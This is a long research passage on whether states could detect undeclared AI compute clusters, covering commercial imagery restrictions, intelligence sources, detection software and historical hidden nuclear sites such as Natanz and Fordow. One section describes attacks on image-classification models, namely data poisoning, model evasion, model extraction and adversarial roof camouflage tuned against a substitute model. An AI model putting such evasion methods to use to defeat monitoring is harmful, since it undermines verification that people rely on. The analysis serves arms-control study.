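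### Who controls the pictures

The physical half of the Horinger estimate depends on someone being willing to sell the images. Epoch AI's model needs the number of fans on a cooling unit, and Epoch finds images with a resolution of 30 cm or finer helpful for counting them. The free Sentinel-2 images are too coarse for that, so an analyst who had only those would have Horinger's location and building dates but no power estimate.

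The US government can restrict who gets the sharper satellite images. Under the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992, a company needs a federal licence to operate a private imaging satellite, and the government can, on national security grounds, order licensees to limit what they collect or distribute, a power known as shutter control. The government can also cut off access to its own portal for commercial images, as it did to Ukraine for several days in March 2025 during a pause in intelligence-sharing. Those images came from Maxar, whose imagery business, since renamed Vantor, supplied the August 2026 pictures of cooling equipment at Horinger.

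The Iran war of 2026 brought a much longer interruption. According to Kelevitch's *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (2026), American companies had withheld commercial images since April at the government's request. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in July that Planet Labs, one of the main suppliers, had restored its Middle East imagery. If so, the restoration was partial or brief, since Ballinger and Toombs' *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to See* (2026) describes a blackout for much of the year. Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026) relayed New York Times reporting that the administration was pressing companies to withhold high-resolution images of conflict zones. At the end of November, Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026)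 reported that Planet Labs was restricting images of the region because Washington feared that Iran would use them to attack American troops. The limits also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon, where the images help outsiders assess civilian damage.

The commercial satellite companies seem to have acted on requests. Ballinger, an open-source researcher, says they complied because the American government is their biggest customer. Formal control may follow, since the House intelligence committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole industry, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026).

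Investigators found ways around the restrictions, but these have limits that matter for AI clusters. Kelevitch recounts that the Washington Post counted at least 228 damaged structures and items of equipment across 15 American military sites. Its reporters located 128 satellite images published by Iranian state-affiliated media and checked 109 of them against Sentinel-2 imagery. This worked because one side in the war wanted the damage seen. Nobody would publish sharp pictures of a secret cluster unless a rival government chose to. Kevin O'Connell, whom NEWSru.co.il identifies as head of the US Office of Space Commerce, pointed out that China could easily supply its own images of the restricted areas. It would be unlikely to release images of its own secret sites.

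The US government has little reason to block images of a Chinese campus, so these restrictions would do little to hide a Chinese violation. They would help hide a site in the United States or a friendly country. For example, anyone who tried to repeat the study of the Ajman site in the United Arab Emirates in 2026 may have had trouble buying recent images from American suppliers.

Losing commercial images hurts civilian analysts more than it hurts a government with its own satellites, so a poor civilian result during a blackout would understate what the United States or China could see. But many parties to an AI agreement would have few or no good imaging satellites and would depend on the same suppliers as Epoch AI, so Ukraine's experience is a fair guide to their position.

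### Chinese records and the cost of publishing

A government can withdraw documents more easily than pictures. In 2023 the Chinese data company Wind cut off some overseas clients' access to corporate registry information, and CNKI, the country's largest academic database, suspended much foreign access to statistical yearbooks, dissertations and conference papers. Chinese supercomputer owners were already disclosing less. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* links the change to American sanctions, which often followed Chinese announcements of new machines. In 2022 Chinese owners stopped submitting systems to the Top500, a voluntary ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers.

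This looks like a test of state-backed secrecy, which had less effect than one might expect. The number of Chinese systems that Epoch AI's researchers added to their older database fell for 2021 and 2022 and rose again for 2024. They estimate that they consistently covered between 10% and 20% of Chinese AI computing performance, about the same share as in the United States. But a method that misses at least 80% of capacity in both countries is poorly suited to detecting a change in secrecy. The same database accounted for only about 2% of the Nvidia chips designed for sale in China. Chinese announcements often omit the type and number of chips, which may explain how analysts could know a system's performance but not what chips it contained.

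The older database was compiled without images, and its method would be of little use against a builder who said nothing. The researchers searched Google for phrases such as "AI supercomputer", in 12-day windows from 2019 to 2025, and collected more than 20,000 web pages, which contained about 2,500 possible systems. Analysts also drew on existing lists, and two Chinese-language analysts made targeted searches. Nearly all of these routes depended on something already written. For most systems, even the opening date was taken from the first report, which would not exist if the builder had stayed silent. The researchers expect these dates to be a few weeks or months late.

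The researchers also worried that publishing their results would destroy their sources. They withheld their method for finding Chinese systems and removed identifying details from the paper, because Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports had been redacted or replaced with malware. In the public database, Epoch AI removed the names and links of Chinese systems and rounded their specifications to one significant figure, keeping the full records private. Outsiders who judged open-source tracking of China by the public database therefore saw less than Epoch AI knew.

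The withholding supports both sides of the dispute. It means that the public record understated what civilians had found, but also that the analysts thought a Chinese response could take away part of their evidence. A state hiding a treaty violation would have a much stronger motive to respond than one embarrassed by a news story. A violator can also learn what to remove from any method that analysts publish in full. Intelligence agencies face the same problem and usually keep quiet, which makes it harder for a government to persuade other parties that a violation took place.

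Epoch AI has since retired the older database, and its successor names Horinger openly, with dated images and a list of sources. Relying on images may make naming the site less risky, because local officials can't delete pictures that Vantor has already sold. But they could still take down the local notice about the fourth building's completion filing.

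## What can state intelligence see that civilians cannot?

A builder who hides a site removes much of the evidence civilian analysts use, starting with the announcement that tells them where to look. Open-source results understate what states could detect only if intelligence agencies can more than make up for that loss. Agencies have several sources that civilians lack or have in weaker form.

| Source | Nearest civilian equivalent | Discovery | Characterisation |
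|---|---|---|---|
| Sharper optical images | Commercial images at about 30 cm | Little help | Helps |
| More frequent images | Daily images at 3 m, sharper ones several times a day | Some help | Some help |
| Thermal images | Commercial satellites and drones | Little help | Shows whether a site is running |
| Radar images | Commercial radar satellites | Some help, mainly with construction and ships | Little help |
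| Underground and underwater sensors | Scientific instruments | Some help at close range | Little help |
| Intercepted communications | None that is legal | Helps | Helps |
| Cyber access | None that is legal | Helps | Helps |
| Insiders and defectors | People who talk to journalists | Helps | Helps |
| Customs, banking, grid and sales records | Published filings and data for sale | Helps, but may not give an address | Some help |

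### Sharper and more frequent pictures

The best public evidence on spy satellites is a photograph that President Trump tweeted after a rocket exploded on its launch pad at Semnan, Iran, in August 2019. *How Trump Used Classified Intel to Troll Iran* (Pollack 2019) describes how a colleague, Dave Schmerler, had been watching the pad for about a week in daily commercial pictures with a resolution of three metres, meaning that each pixel covers three metres of ground, and saw the smoke. Trump's photograph, tweeted the next day, was of an intelligence slide that showed the same pad so sharply that the words painted along its edge were legible.

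MPR News' *President Trump tweets sensitive surveillance image of Iran* (2019) quotes Ankit Panda of the Federation of American Scientists, who put the image's resolution at "well below 20 centimeters". Pollack guessed it was a few centimetres. Some of the sharpest images then on sale had a resolution of 46 cm. Melissa Hanham of the Open Nuclear Network thought a drone might have taken the picture, because the atmosphere starts to blur satellite images at around 9 to 11 cm. *Trump tweeted an image from a spy satellite, declassified document shows* (Brumfiel, 2022) reports that aerospace experts soon traced it to USA 224, a classified satellite widely believed to be a KH-11. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses such images for the American government, declassified the slide with the image in 2022 but blacked out many details, and the satellite's true resolution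 is still secret.

If the American president's 2019 image had a resolution of 10 cm, it would have 21 times as many pixels per square metre as a 46 cm image and nine times as many as a 30 cm one. Commercial operators are closing the gap slowly. Vantor sells images in the 30 cm class and plans 20 cm satellites for 2029 at the earliest, according to Via Satellite's *Vantor Introduces New Satellite Classes for High Resolution Imaging, Frequent Revisits* (2026). Albedo, an American company that had planned to sell 10 cm images, has left the imagery business to build satellites for other operators, according to Payload's *Albedo Drops Its Commercial Imagery Business*. Civilians will therefore probably still have less detailed images in 2029 than the president had in 2019.

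At Semnan, though, a civilian had already detected the explosion in imagery with three-metre pixels. The classified image added detail about the wreckage, including a damaged trailer identified in the slide's caption. Sharper images of an AI cluster would help in much the same way. Analysts can already count cooling fans at 30 cm resolution. At 10 cm they could perhaps recognise a chiller's model, and so better estimate its capacity, or examine crates during a delivery, but they still could not see the chips through the roof.

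Sharp images are also an inefficient way to search large areas. Each of Vantor's newest satellites photographs a strip 10 km wide, according to the Polar Geospatial Center's *Vantor Satellite Constellation*. Covering China once would take about 960,000 km of such strips, or 24 times the Earth's circumference. Nobody outside government knows how wide a strip a KH-11 photographs, but The Cipher Brief's *America's Intelligence Satellites Are Proliferating* describes the most sensitive American imaging satellites as "singular, expensive, and irreplaceable". An agency therefore has good reason to point them at places it already suspects.

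Daily satellite pictures are enough to catch construction, so more frequent ones would add little for that purpose. The first building at Horinger took about 16 months, and Planet's roughly 200 satellites already photograph much of the Earth every day, according to Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space*. Vantor plans a fleet that could revisit a place every 15 minutes, with the first satellites due in 2027. That would help analysts follow deliveries and make it harder for a builder to do revealing work between passes.

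### Heat, radar and sound

Wasil and colleagues call infrared imaging particularly promising for concealed data centers, because computing hardware gives off heat that is hard to mask. The commercial evidence mostly concerns known sites. In SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, a drone survey of a 50 MW building in Vineland found cooling equipment across the roof but no heat coming from it. The building looked finished but was not running, although its reported start date was October 2025. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* advertises the same service from orbit. Both firms are selling a product, but the physics is simple, and a state's own thermal sensors could presumably do this at least as well.

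Heat is a weaker guide to an unknown site, since factories and power stations are hot too. In some settings a better sensor would not help at all. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* works this out for a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed, drawing 150 to 200 MW. The study estimates how much the cluster warms the water flowing past it:

warming = heat released / (heat capacity of seawater × current speed × width of the cluster × depth of water that mixes)

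A classified satellite might measure sea temperature more precisely than a commercial one, but the sea's natural variation would limit both. If a cluster 100 m wide releases 200 MW of heat into the sea and the heat mixes through 10 m of water, a current of 0.17 metres per second keeps the warming to 0.3°C, which is within that variation. Coastal currents are usually faster than that. In a still lake the warming would be at least 0.7°C, so a builder would avoid lakes.

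Sound is a better test of what states can add, because navies have listening equipment that civilians don't. The American SOSUS network, built to track submarines, can pick up less than a watt of sound from several hundred kilometres away. But it relies on a deep layer of ocean that carries sound over long distances, and existing underwater data centers lie in about 35 m of water or less. The study estimates that a sonobuoy, a floating microphone dropped by a ship or aircraft, would have to be within 5 to 20 km of the cluster. That usually means entering the suspected country's territorial sea, which extends 22 km from the coast. The sonobuoy would pick up a steady hum at 100 or 120 Hz, which wind farms, pumping stations and ships' generators also make.

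Radar works at night and through cloud, but it cannot penetrate buildings or seawater. For an underwater site, its main use would be watching ships. Perhaps 20 to 30 of the world's roughly 60 cable-laying vessels can lay the heavy power cables a large cluster needs. Radar can detect a ship that has switched off its tracking signal, but fishing regulators already use radar this way, so a state would have no great advantage over civilians.

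The study rates the seabed as a less likely hiding place than a mine, an excavated cavern or an ordinary-looking industrial building. Agencies could look for underground sites with geophysical sensors, which measure effects such as ground vibrations. Of the eight sets of proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU*, only *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) includes these sensors. There is no public estimate of how small or how deep a cluster would have to be to escape detection.

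Excavating an underground cluster may be easier to detect than running it. *How to Catch a GPU* puts the floor area for 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 2,000 square metres. A cavern for 100,000, with a six-metre ceiling, would mean removing 120,000 cubic metres of rock, not counting access tunnels or cooling plant. Analysts with smaller budgets than any state's have found tunnelling in commercial satellite images, as at Lop Nur. A builder who took over an old mine would avoid most of the digging.

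### Messages, networks and people

States' better sensors mostly add detail about places that analysts are already watching. Civilians usually learn of those places from something the builder or an official chose to publish. A state that hides a cluster can stop publishing, but it still has to tell contractors, engineers and a power company what to do, and foreign intelligence agencies can try to intercept their communications or recruit them. Communications and human sources therefore probably account for most of the difference between what a state and a civilian could find.

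A single intercepted call between a contractor and a utility could reveal both a site's location and its power needs. The United States and China both have satellites for intercepting signals. The Cipher Brief lists large signals collectors among the most sensitive American satellites. ANI's *China poses a serious threat to American space dominance* (2026), which summarises a Defense Intelligence Agency report published in October, reports that China has some in geostationary orbit, where they stay above the same part of the Earth. Neither source indicates what such satellites could reveal about a construction project. *How to Catch a GPU* does not estimate the smallest cluster that signals intelligence could find, because a careful builder can suppress the signals. What signals intelligence can detect and what it has found are both classified.

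Wasil and colleagues suggest monitoring electricity use through grid data obtained by espionage. Cyber access to this data could give a state something close to a list of addresses of possible AI clusters, because a cluster draws nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. The list would include many innocent sites, such as cryptocurrency mines, which have the same flat demand. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 of these mines in the United States, with an estimated capacity of 10,275 MW. The list could also miss a cluster built inside a power plant, an evasion Wasil and colleagues mention, because its consumption might never appear in a customer's records.

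A state with access to the operator's network at a known site might see which chips are installed and what they are running. Public records often don't show even whether a site is used for AI. Xie and colleagues screened 451 candidates and could confirm only 181 from public records. States could also gain access through the equipment inside a data center. According to Lawfare, the US Commerce Department drafted a rule restricting sales of Chinese equipment for American data centers, and the Trump administration shelved it in early 2026. A secret military cluster would be a harder target than a commercial one, because its operator could vet every supplier and keep the machines off the internet.

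Insiders can supply the location and the contents together. The chance of finding one depends heavily on how many people know. Suppose that each person who knows of a site has one chance in 1,000 each year of telling a foreign agency, and that each decides independently. The chance that at least one of *N* people does so within a year is

1 − 0.999^*N*

which is 18% for 200 people and 86% for 2,000. The one in 1,000 is invented. The assumption of independence favours the agency, because people on a secret project go through the same vetting and fear the same punishment. Still, the sum shows why Wasil and colleagues list keeping the organisation small among the ways to defeat whistleblowers. It also shows what a large construction workforce might cost the builder, since a labourer who has no idea what the building is for can still report where it is.

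Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective and point to strong precedents. Money can help, and American regulators paid three whistleblowers $83 million in a case against Merrill Lynch. But a law protected those whistleblowers, and Wasil and colleagues accept that a determined state could physically or digitally stop its employees from contacting anyone. An intelligence agency can recruit and pay spies without such a law, though the public does not know how many spies it has or whether any work near a data center programme.

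Governments can also demand records, such as banks' reports of suspicious payments. One such report in the early 2010s exposed an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million. The American Blue Lantern programme checks what foreign buyers do with exported defence equipment, and Wasil and colleagues would adapt it to AI hardware. Baker and colleagues add that data centers need many specialised components besides chips, so suppliers' private files could reveal a hidden site. These records are most useful when goods or payments cross a border. A Chinese cluster with Huawei chips, Chinese chillers and payments through state banks would leave few records that foreign governments could obtain, although a count of the chips a country makes could still show that some were missing.

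### Could software replace the tip?

An agency without an informant could try to examine every building, and two kinds of software make that more feasible. One compares new images with old ones and flags changes. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026), a former NGA director for analysis, regards this technology as mature. The other kind looks for data centers directly. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that a classifier Joshua Clymer released in 2025 found every data center above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below that size, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW.

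The likely reason is cooling. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, against 3% of smaller ones. A 10 MW data center tends to have a row of towers beside a building of 2,000 square metres, which is unusual for a building that size. A 1 MW site can instead use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. Clymer's result suggests that automated discovery is further along than the Federation of American Scientists judged when it called it mostly conceptual. But the result comes from one small test, and the estimate based on it assumes that nobody is hiding their data centers.

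A classifier that finds every large site can still be useless for searching a country if it flags too many ordinary buildings. Suppose a country has one million large industrial buildings, and ten of them house undeclared clusters. A classifier that caught nine of the ten and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 ordinary buildings would produce about 1,009 suspects. Analysts would have to check all of them, and fewer than 1% would be undeclared clusters.

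Suppose an informant reports that one of the clusters is in a district with 2,000 such buildings. The same software would flag about three of them, and one of the three would probably be the cluster. An agency could photograph all three with its best satellite that week. So even a tip without an address can make mediocre software useful. Civilians already have the pictures and could write the software. A state's advantage is that it can get such a tip about a site nobody has announced.

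The builder can attack the software as well. He (2026), in *The emerging AI battlespace*, sorts the attacks on satellite image analysis into four kinds:

- **Data poisoning** plants misleading examples in the images used to train a model.
- **Model evasion** alters what the model sees, sometimes so slightly that a person would not notice, so that it gives the wrong answer.
- **Data inference** extracts the images a model learned from, which may reveal what an agency is looking for.
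- **Model extraction** builds a copy of a model by querying it many times and recording the answers.

A builder could not send queries to a classified model, but it could train a rough substitute on the many data centers with public locations. It could then try different roof patterns and equipment layouts until the substitute stopped flagging them. It is uncertain whether the disguise would also fool the real model. He writes that researchers have yet to investigate thoroughly how well adversarial camouflage works against satellites. The same technique could in theory create decoys, and in the example above a few thousand decoys would protect the real clusters more than hiding one cluster better.

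Simpler disguises need no knowledge of AI. A builder could move the cooling indoors, and Amazon's standard data centers already lack visible fans. Human analysts might recognize a data center despite a painted roof that fooled the software, but only if the software sent them the image.

### What agencies do with what they have

States that have these means do not necessarily use them to look for data centers. According to Pierson, American intelligence and defence organisations still relied mainly on people scanning images by hand as of January 2026. The main obstacles to automation are institutional. Developers often cannot get the classified images they need to retrain a model, the approval process freezes software that should keep learning, and analysts who are personally accountable for their judgments are reluctant to defer to a machine. Pierson is arguing for faster adoption and so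 has reason to emphasise the delays, but was also in charge of this kind of work.

He makes a similar complaint about satellite analysis in general, that organisations have too few trained people and that those people can miss things when they aren't sure what they are looking for. Analysts searching for a disguised building without a tip could miss it for that reason. The search would also compete with the monitoring of missiles, warships and current wars for the same analysts and satellites.

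Pierson also finds that the agencies have a lasting bias towards treating commercial and open-source information as a supplement to their own. It is safe to assume that an agency can read the civilian databases, but less safe to assume that anyone there has started a search from them. If nobody has, the state could detect less than its means allow, and in an extreme case less than civilians do.

Agencies also buy much of the same imagery. According to Brumfiel, Robert Cardillo, who directed the NGA until 2019, has described commercial images as comparable to the government's, if not quite as good. Cardillo was working for Planet when he said this, but his remark fits the evidence from Semnan.

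Counterintelligence most hampers human and signals sources, which are also the most important. A state planning to break a treaty would expect foreign services to recruit its engineers, and could watch those engineers, restrict their travel and keep their work off ordinary networks. It could also feed a known spy a false location so that the other side wastes effort on an innocent factory or embarrasses itself. Hanham said that releasing the Semnan picture risked "giving away the way you know things". The agencies' secrecy about their methods also prevents outsiders from checking how well those methods work.

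The public evidence supports the view that a state would find more hidden clusters than civilians would. It offers no basis for a number.

### Which state is searching?

What states could detect depends on the state, and few have most of the means in the table. China is one of those few. By mid-2026 it had more than 510 satellites capable of intelligence work, triple the number in 2018, and could photograph any place on Earth within 30 minutes, according to ANI's summary of the Defense Intelligence Agency report. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* lists satellites with optical, multispectral, radar and radiofrequency sensors among them. American military agencies have an interest in stressing Chinese strength, and many of these satellites belong to commercial or civil programmes. Even so, official public accounts of China's satellites are clearer than those of America's best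 ones, whose performance the United States does not publish.

Two states with equally good equipment could have very different chances of detecting each other's undeclared clusters. A Chinese agency searching the United States could start from permits, county meetings and local newspapers, unless Washington had exempted the site. An American agency searching China would start with much less public information and depend more on intercepts and informants.

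Most other parties to a treaty would have to buy images or ask an ally. Buying is getting easier in one respect. The Defense Intelligence Agency accuses Chinese companies of supplying imagery to state actors that Western providers refuse to serve. But a state cannot buy a network of informants or decades of practice at intercepting messages. Without them, its chance of finding a hidden cluster would be close to a civilian's, and the record of finding openly built sites almost certainly overstates that chance. Intelligence from the United States or China could improve its chances, but the state might have to accept that intelligence without seeing where it came from.

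## Have states found hidden facilities before the public did?

States have hidden weapons plants from one another for decades, and how those plants were discovered is the best public evidence of how well a state can detect a facility that its builder is trying to conceal. Nearly all the cases are nuclear or biological, and a plant that makes bomb material differs from an AI cluster in ways that affect the comparison. The cases can still show how far governments have been ahead of the public, and why.

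Several of the cases involve uranium enrichment, in which centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed to raise the share of the uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. Slightly enriched uranium can fuel power stations, and highly enriched uranium can be used in bombs. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that have no nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects declared sites. An enrichment plant that such a state hides from the IAEA is the closest historical parallel to an undeclared AI cluster.

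| Case | Work began | A foreign government knew | The public knew | Main tip or proof | What outsiders got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | Early 1970s, in its large secret form | Suspicion from about 1979, proof in 1989 | 1992 | Defectors | The scale |
| Iraq's uranium enrichment | Early 1980s | In part before 1991 | 1991 | Inspections after the Gulf War | How close Iraq was to a bomb |
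| Natanz, Iran | 2001 | About December 2001 | August 2002 | Satellite images and purchasing records | Exiles called it a fuel production plant |
| Fordow, Iran | 2002 | By January 2009 at the latest, "several years" earlier by official accounts | September 2009 | Air defence missiles, excavation, undisclosed sources | It looked like an ordinary military tunnel |
| Al Kibar, Syria | About 2001 | Spring 2007 | September 2007 (bombing), April 2008 (official account) | Photographs from inside | Analysts had seen the building without knowing its purpose |
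| Yongbyon enrichment hall, North Korea | 2009, by North Korea's account | Unclear | November 2010 | North Korea showed it to visitors | How far the work had got |
| Iraq's suspected weapons | No stockpiles existed | False alarm, 2002 | 2002 | Intercepts, images and informants | The central charge |
| Missile silo fields, China | 2020 to 2021 | Unclear | June to August 2021 | State media video, then commercial images | The size of the planned force |

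The third column is the weakest, because most of its dates come from officials describing their own successes.

### Natanz

Iran began building two enrichment plants at Natanz in 2001, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004). The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, was credited with the discovery after it named Natanz and a second site at Arak at an August 14, 2002 press conference in Washington, which the Carnegie Endowment (2012) describes.

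Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar, rejects that version in Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006). He relies on a December 2002 article by Mark Hibbs, a journalist at the trade publication *Nuclear Fuel*. Unnamed Western officials told Hibbs that American analysts had been growing more suspicious of both sites for about a year, based on reconnaissance images and information about purchases. About six months before the article, and so a few weeks before the press conference, the IAEA received the exact coordinates, and its staff began studying commercial satellite images of both sites. Lewis thinks somebody leaked the finding to the exiles, who then got the details wrong. In December 2002 Corey Hinderstein, an analyst at a private institute, became the first person to publicly identify Natanz as a centrifuge plant, with the help of commercial images.

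On this account, the United States knew about eight months before the public and within a year of the start of construction. The evidence is decent but not conclusive. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, said in a February 2004 speech, *Iraq and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Tenet 2004), that it was "flat wrong" to say the exiles' reports had surprised his agency. But he was defending the CIA against David Kay, the former head of its weapons search in Iraq, who did not back down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Chief Saw No Imminent Threat in Iraq*. Mohamed ElBaradei, who ran the IAEA, is a better witness because he had little reason to flatter the CIA. Lewis notes that ElBaradei confirmed the six-month figure to the Associated Press.

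Other official statements suggest that states did not find Natanz first. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) records that ElBaradei asked Iran about the site in September 2002, and mentions only the media reports of August. An inspectorate would not normally name a government that had given it coordinates, so the lack of any mention of one proves little. Lewis (2007), in *NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz*, quotes John Negroponte, a former director of national intelligence who did not hold that post in 2002, giving the credit to opponents of the regime inside Iran. The Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran* reports a widespread belief that Israeli intelligence gave the exiles their evidence. If that is true, a state still found the site first and used the exiles to make it public.

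A human source may have helped before there was a site to photograph. Lewis cites Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine*, which reports that in the 1990s American intelligence recruited Urs Tinner, a member of the network through which the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology. If American intelligence knew Iran was buying centrifuges, it had good reason to look for a building that would house them.

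The IAEA knew where the plant was but not how far Iran had got in building it. Inspectors first visited on February 21, 2003, more than six months after the date Hibbs gave for the handover of coordinates. They found the pilot plant nearly finished, with more than 100 of about 1,000 planned centrifuge casings in place. The Arms Control Association quoted an American official as saying that the progress had surprised the inspectors.

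Iran had probably not yet broken its duty to declare Natanz. Its agreement with the IAEA required a declaration only 180 days before nuclear material arrived at a new plant, and Iran did not accept an earlier deadline until February 2003. Iran could therefore leave the construction undeclared for about two years without violating that rule.

Smaller sites stayed hidden longer. Iran first told inspectors that its centrifuge research was about five years old, but later admitted that it had begun in 1985. From 1995 much of the work took place at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran. By 2002 Iran was feeding uranium into as many as 19 centrifuges there, compared with the more than 50,000 it planned for the main plant at Natanz. The IAEA raised the workshop with Iran in February 2003, citing open sources. Iran then moved equipment out, renovated part of the building and delayed sampling.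 Public documents do not show whether any foreign government had located the workshop while it was running.

### Fordow

The leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced on September 25, 2009, that Iran was building another enrichment plant, in a tunnel complex on a Revolutionary Guard base near Qom. Iran had sent the IAEA a short and vague letter about the plant four days earlier.

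In the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), officials said they had been looking for a hidden second plant in Iran. They reasoned that inspectors at Natanz would notice any attempt to make bomb material there, so a government that wanted the option of a bomb would need another plant. They said they had known of the facility for several years but had waited to reveal it because a tunnel at an early stage "could have multiple uses". They refused to say which of the three countries had found it, or in which year.

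According to one remark, Barack Obama first heard about the site in a briefing as president-elect, so the United States knew about it at least eight months before the public did. The only evidence for a longer lead is the officials' word.

Their documents also differ on how sure they were. One official said at the briefing that the information had pointed to a covert centrifuge plant from the beginning. The U.S. government's *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility* and the Arms Control Association's *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed* both date high confidence to 2009. The White House briefing puts the allies' presentation to the IAEA on a Thursday, but the U.S. government's *Public Points for Qom Disclosure* puts it on the Wednesday. This discrepancy matters little, but it is a reminder that officials wrote these documents in a hurry, to support an announcement.

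Iran may have drawn attention to its secret nuclear site by protecting it with missiles. According to the Deccan Herald's *Why Iran confessed to secret nuke site*, Western analysts noticed the missiles and tried to work out what they were protecting, and satellite images then showed digging in the mountainside. The site was still one of several suspected sites, and a British official compared the next phase to a stake-out.

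Sceptics had reasonable grounds at the time. The imagery analyst in Global Issues' *New Doubt Cast on U.S. Claim Qom Plant is Illicit* (2009) said that Iran's military had hundreds of similar tunnel sites. Global Issues' *U.S. Story on Iran Nuke Facility Doesn't Add Up* (2009) noted that nearly all the news coverage relied on one anonymous briefing, and a former official doubted that there had been hard evidence. The inspectors' findings partly answered them. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) reports that member states had supplied extensive details of the plant's design, which matched what inspectors saw inside in October. Pictures of a mountain can't show the layout of the halls, so those states had probably obtained plans or recruited someone who knew them. If, as the American talking points claim, only the most senior officials of Iran's atomic energy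 organisation knew about the project, limiting knowledge to them did not keep it secret.

The start date took another decade to settle. Iran said it had turned an existing military site into an enrichment plant in the second half of 2007. The IAEA told Iran that commercial images showed construction from 2002 to 2004, and again from 2006. The Institute for Science and International Security, a private group, judged that the early tunnels were probably ordinary military ones. *Satellite Imagery Narrows Qom Enrichment Facility Construction Start Date* (Brannan) therefore dated the start of the enrichment plant to between January 2006 and June 2007. In 2018, Israel seized a large part of Iran's nuclear archive. The archive included a photograph from 2004 or earlier of a project code-named Al Ghadir, and the FDD (2019) concluded that Iran had begun building the plant as early as 2002 to make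 weapon-grade uranium. Iran's account was false and the careful private analysis was mistaken, but nobody could show this publicly until the files came out.

Before the announcement, Google Earth already had images of Fordow's tunnel entrances from June 2004 and March 2005, but civilians seem to have had no reason to look at that mountain. Analysts had the same problem with the Ajman data center before its developer announced it.

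Fordow was a fairly successful test of verification, though. When inspectors arrived in October 2009, the halls had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, but none had been installed. The United States estimated that the plant could have made about one bomb's worth of uranium a year, and Iran did not plan to start operating it until 2011.

### Knowing about a programme without knowing the building

Israel bombed a building at Al Kibar, in eastern Syria, in September 2007. In April 2008 American officials said that it had held a reactor, which Syria had started building in about 2001 with North Korean help. American analysts had noticed the building in satellite images but couldn't tell what it was for, because Syria had hidden the reactor's shape behind outer walls and a roof. Officials became confident of its purpose only in the spring of 2007, after obtaining photographs taken inside. By then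 construction had been under way for about six years, and the reactor was close to being able to start up. Private analysts in Washington located the site in commercial satellite images in October 2007, after the press had reported the raid.

Other governments did not tell inspectors what they knew in time for them to visit the building before it was bombed. Baker reports that the IAEA heard about the reactor from Western agencies after the bombing, and took several more years to conclude that the building had "very likely" been a reactor. Syria falsely told inspectors that some suspicious material was for radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping papers listed its use as acid filtration. Despite this contradiction, the IAEA never used its power to demand a special inspection.

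North Korea more clearly shows the gap between detecting a programme and locating a building. Tenet said in 2004 that analysis of hard-to-obtain information had let American diplomats confront the country over a second route to the bomb, enriched uranium. But the public had no confirmed location for an enrichment plant until November 2010, when North Korea showed one to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The plant, which his hosts said contained 2,000 centrifuges, was inside Yongbyon, the country's best-known nuclear complex, where international inspectors had worked until April 2009.

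American officials said the news did not surprise them, which could mean that they knew of the hall or only that they expected one to exist somewhere. North Korea had put the hall in an existing building at a site that foreign satellites watched closely. A state that added an undeclared hall of chips to a declared data center would be hiding it in the same way.

Libya is the best case of intelligence services knowing before the public did, at least as Tenet told it. American and British services had penetrated Libya's foreign suppliers, and so knew when its nuclear programme started, paused and resumed. In 2003 they worked with other countries to stop a shipment of centrifuge parts. When Libya offered to give up its weapons programmes that year, its officials showed a bomb design to visiting Americans and Britons only after the visitors had convinced the Libyans that they already knew what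 the nuclear programme was for. Kay disputed Tenet on this as well, and had told senators that Libya's programme came as a surprise.

### Iraq, in both directions

Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War is the clearest known case of states' own intelligence failing to find hidden facilities. Foreign governments knew that Saddam Hussein wanted a bomb, but they missed much of the work to enrich uranium at undeclared sites. This was partly because Iraq separated uranium with large electromagnets, a method the United States had abandoned decades earlier, while foreign analysts concentrated on centrifuges. George Tenet, a later CIA director, conceded that the CIA and other services had "significantly underestimated" Iraq's progress and that in the early 1990s the country had been only a few years from a weapon. Outsiders learned the extent of the programme after Iraq's defeat, when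 the UN Security Council gave inspectors powers far beyond their usual ones.

Iraq hid its biological weapons for longer, even with inspectors in the country. In 1995 it admitted making biological agents, after inspectors traced its imports of nutrients for growing bacteria. A few weeks later Hussein's son-in-law Husayn Kamil, who controlled the hidden programme, defected, which forced Iraq to admit that it had put the agents into weapons. Tenet said that the UN searched for years without success until Kamil defected, which slightly overstates Kamil's role.

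American agencies overestimated Iraq's weapons programmes in October 2002. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most of them also judged that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found concealed missile work and undeclared laboratories, but not the stockpiles the agencies had expected. David Kay, who had led the search, told the Senate that "we were almost all wrong".

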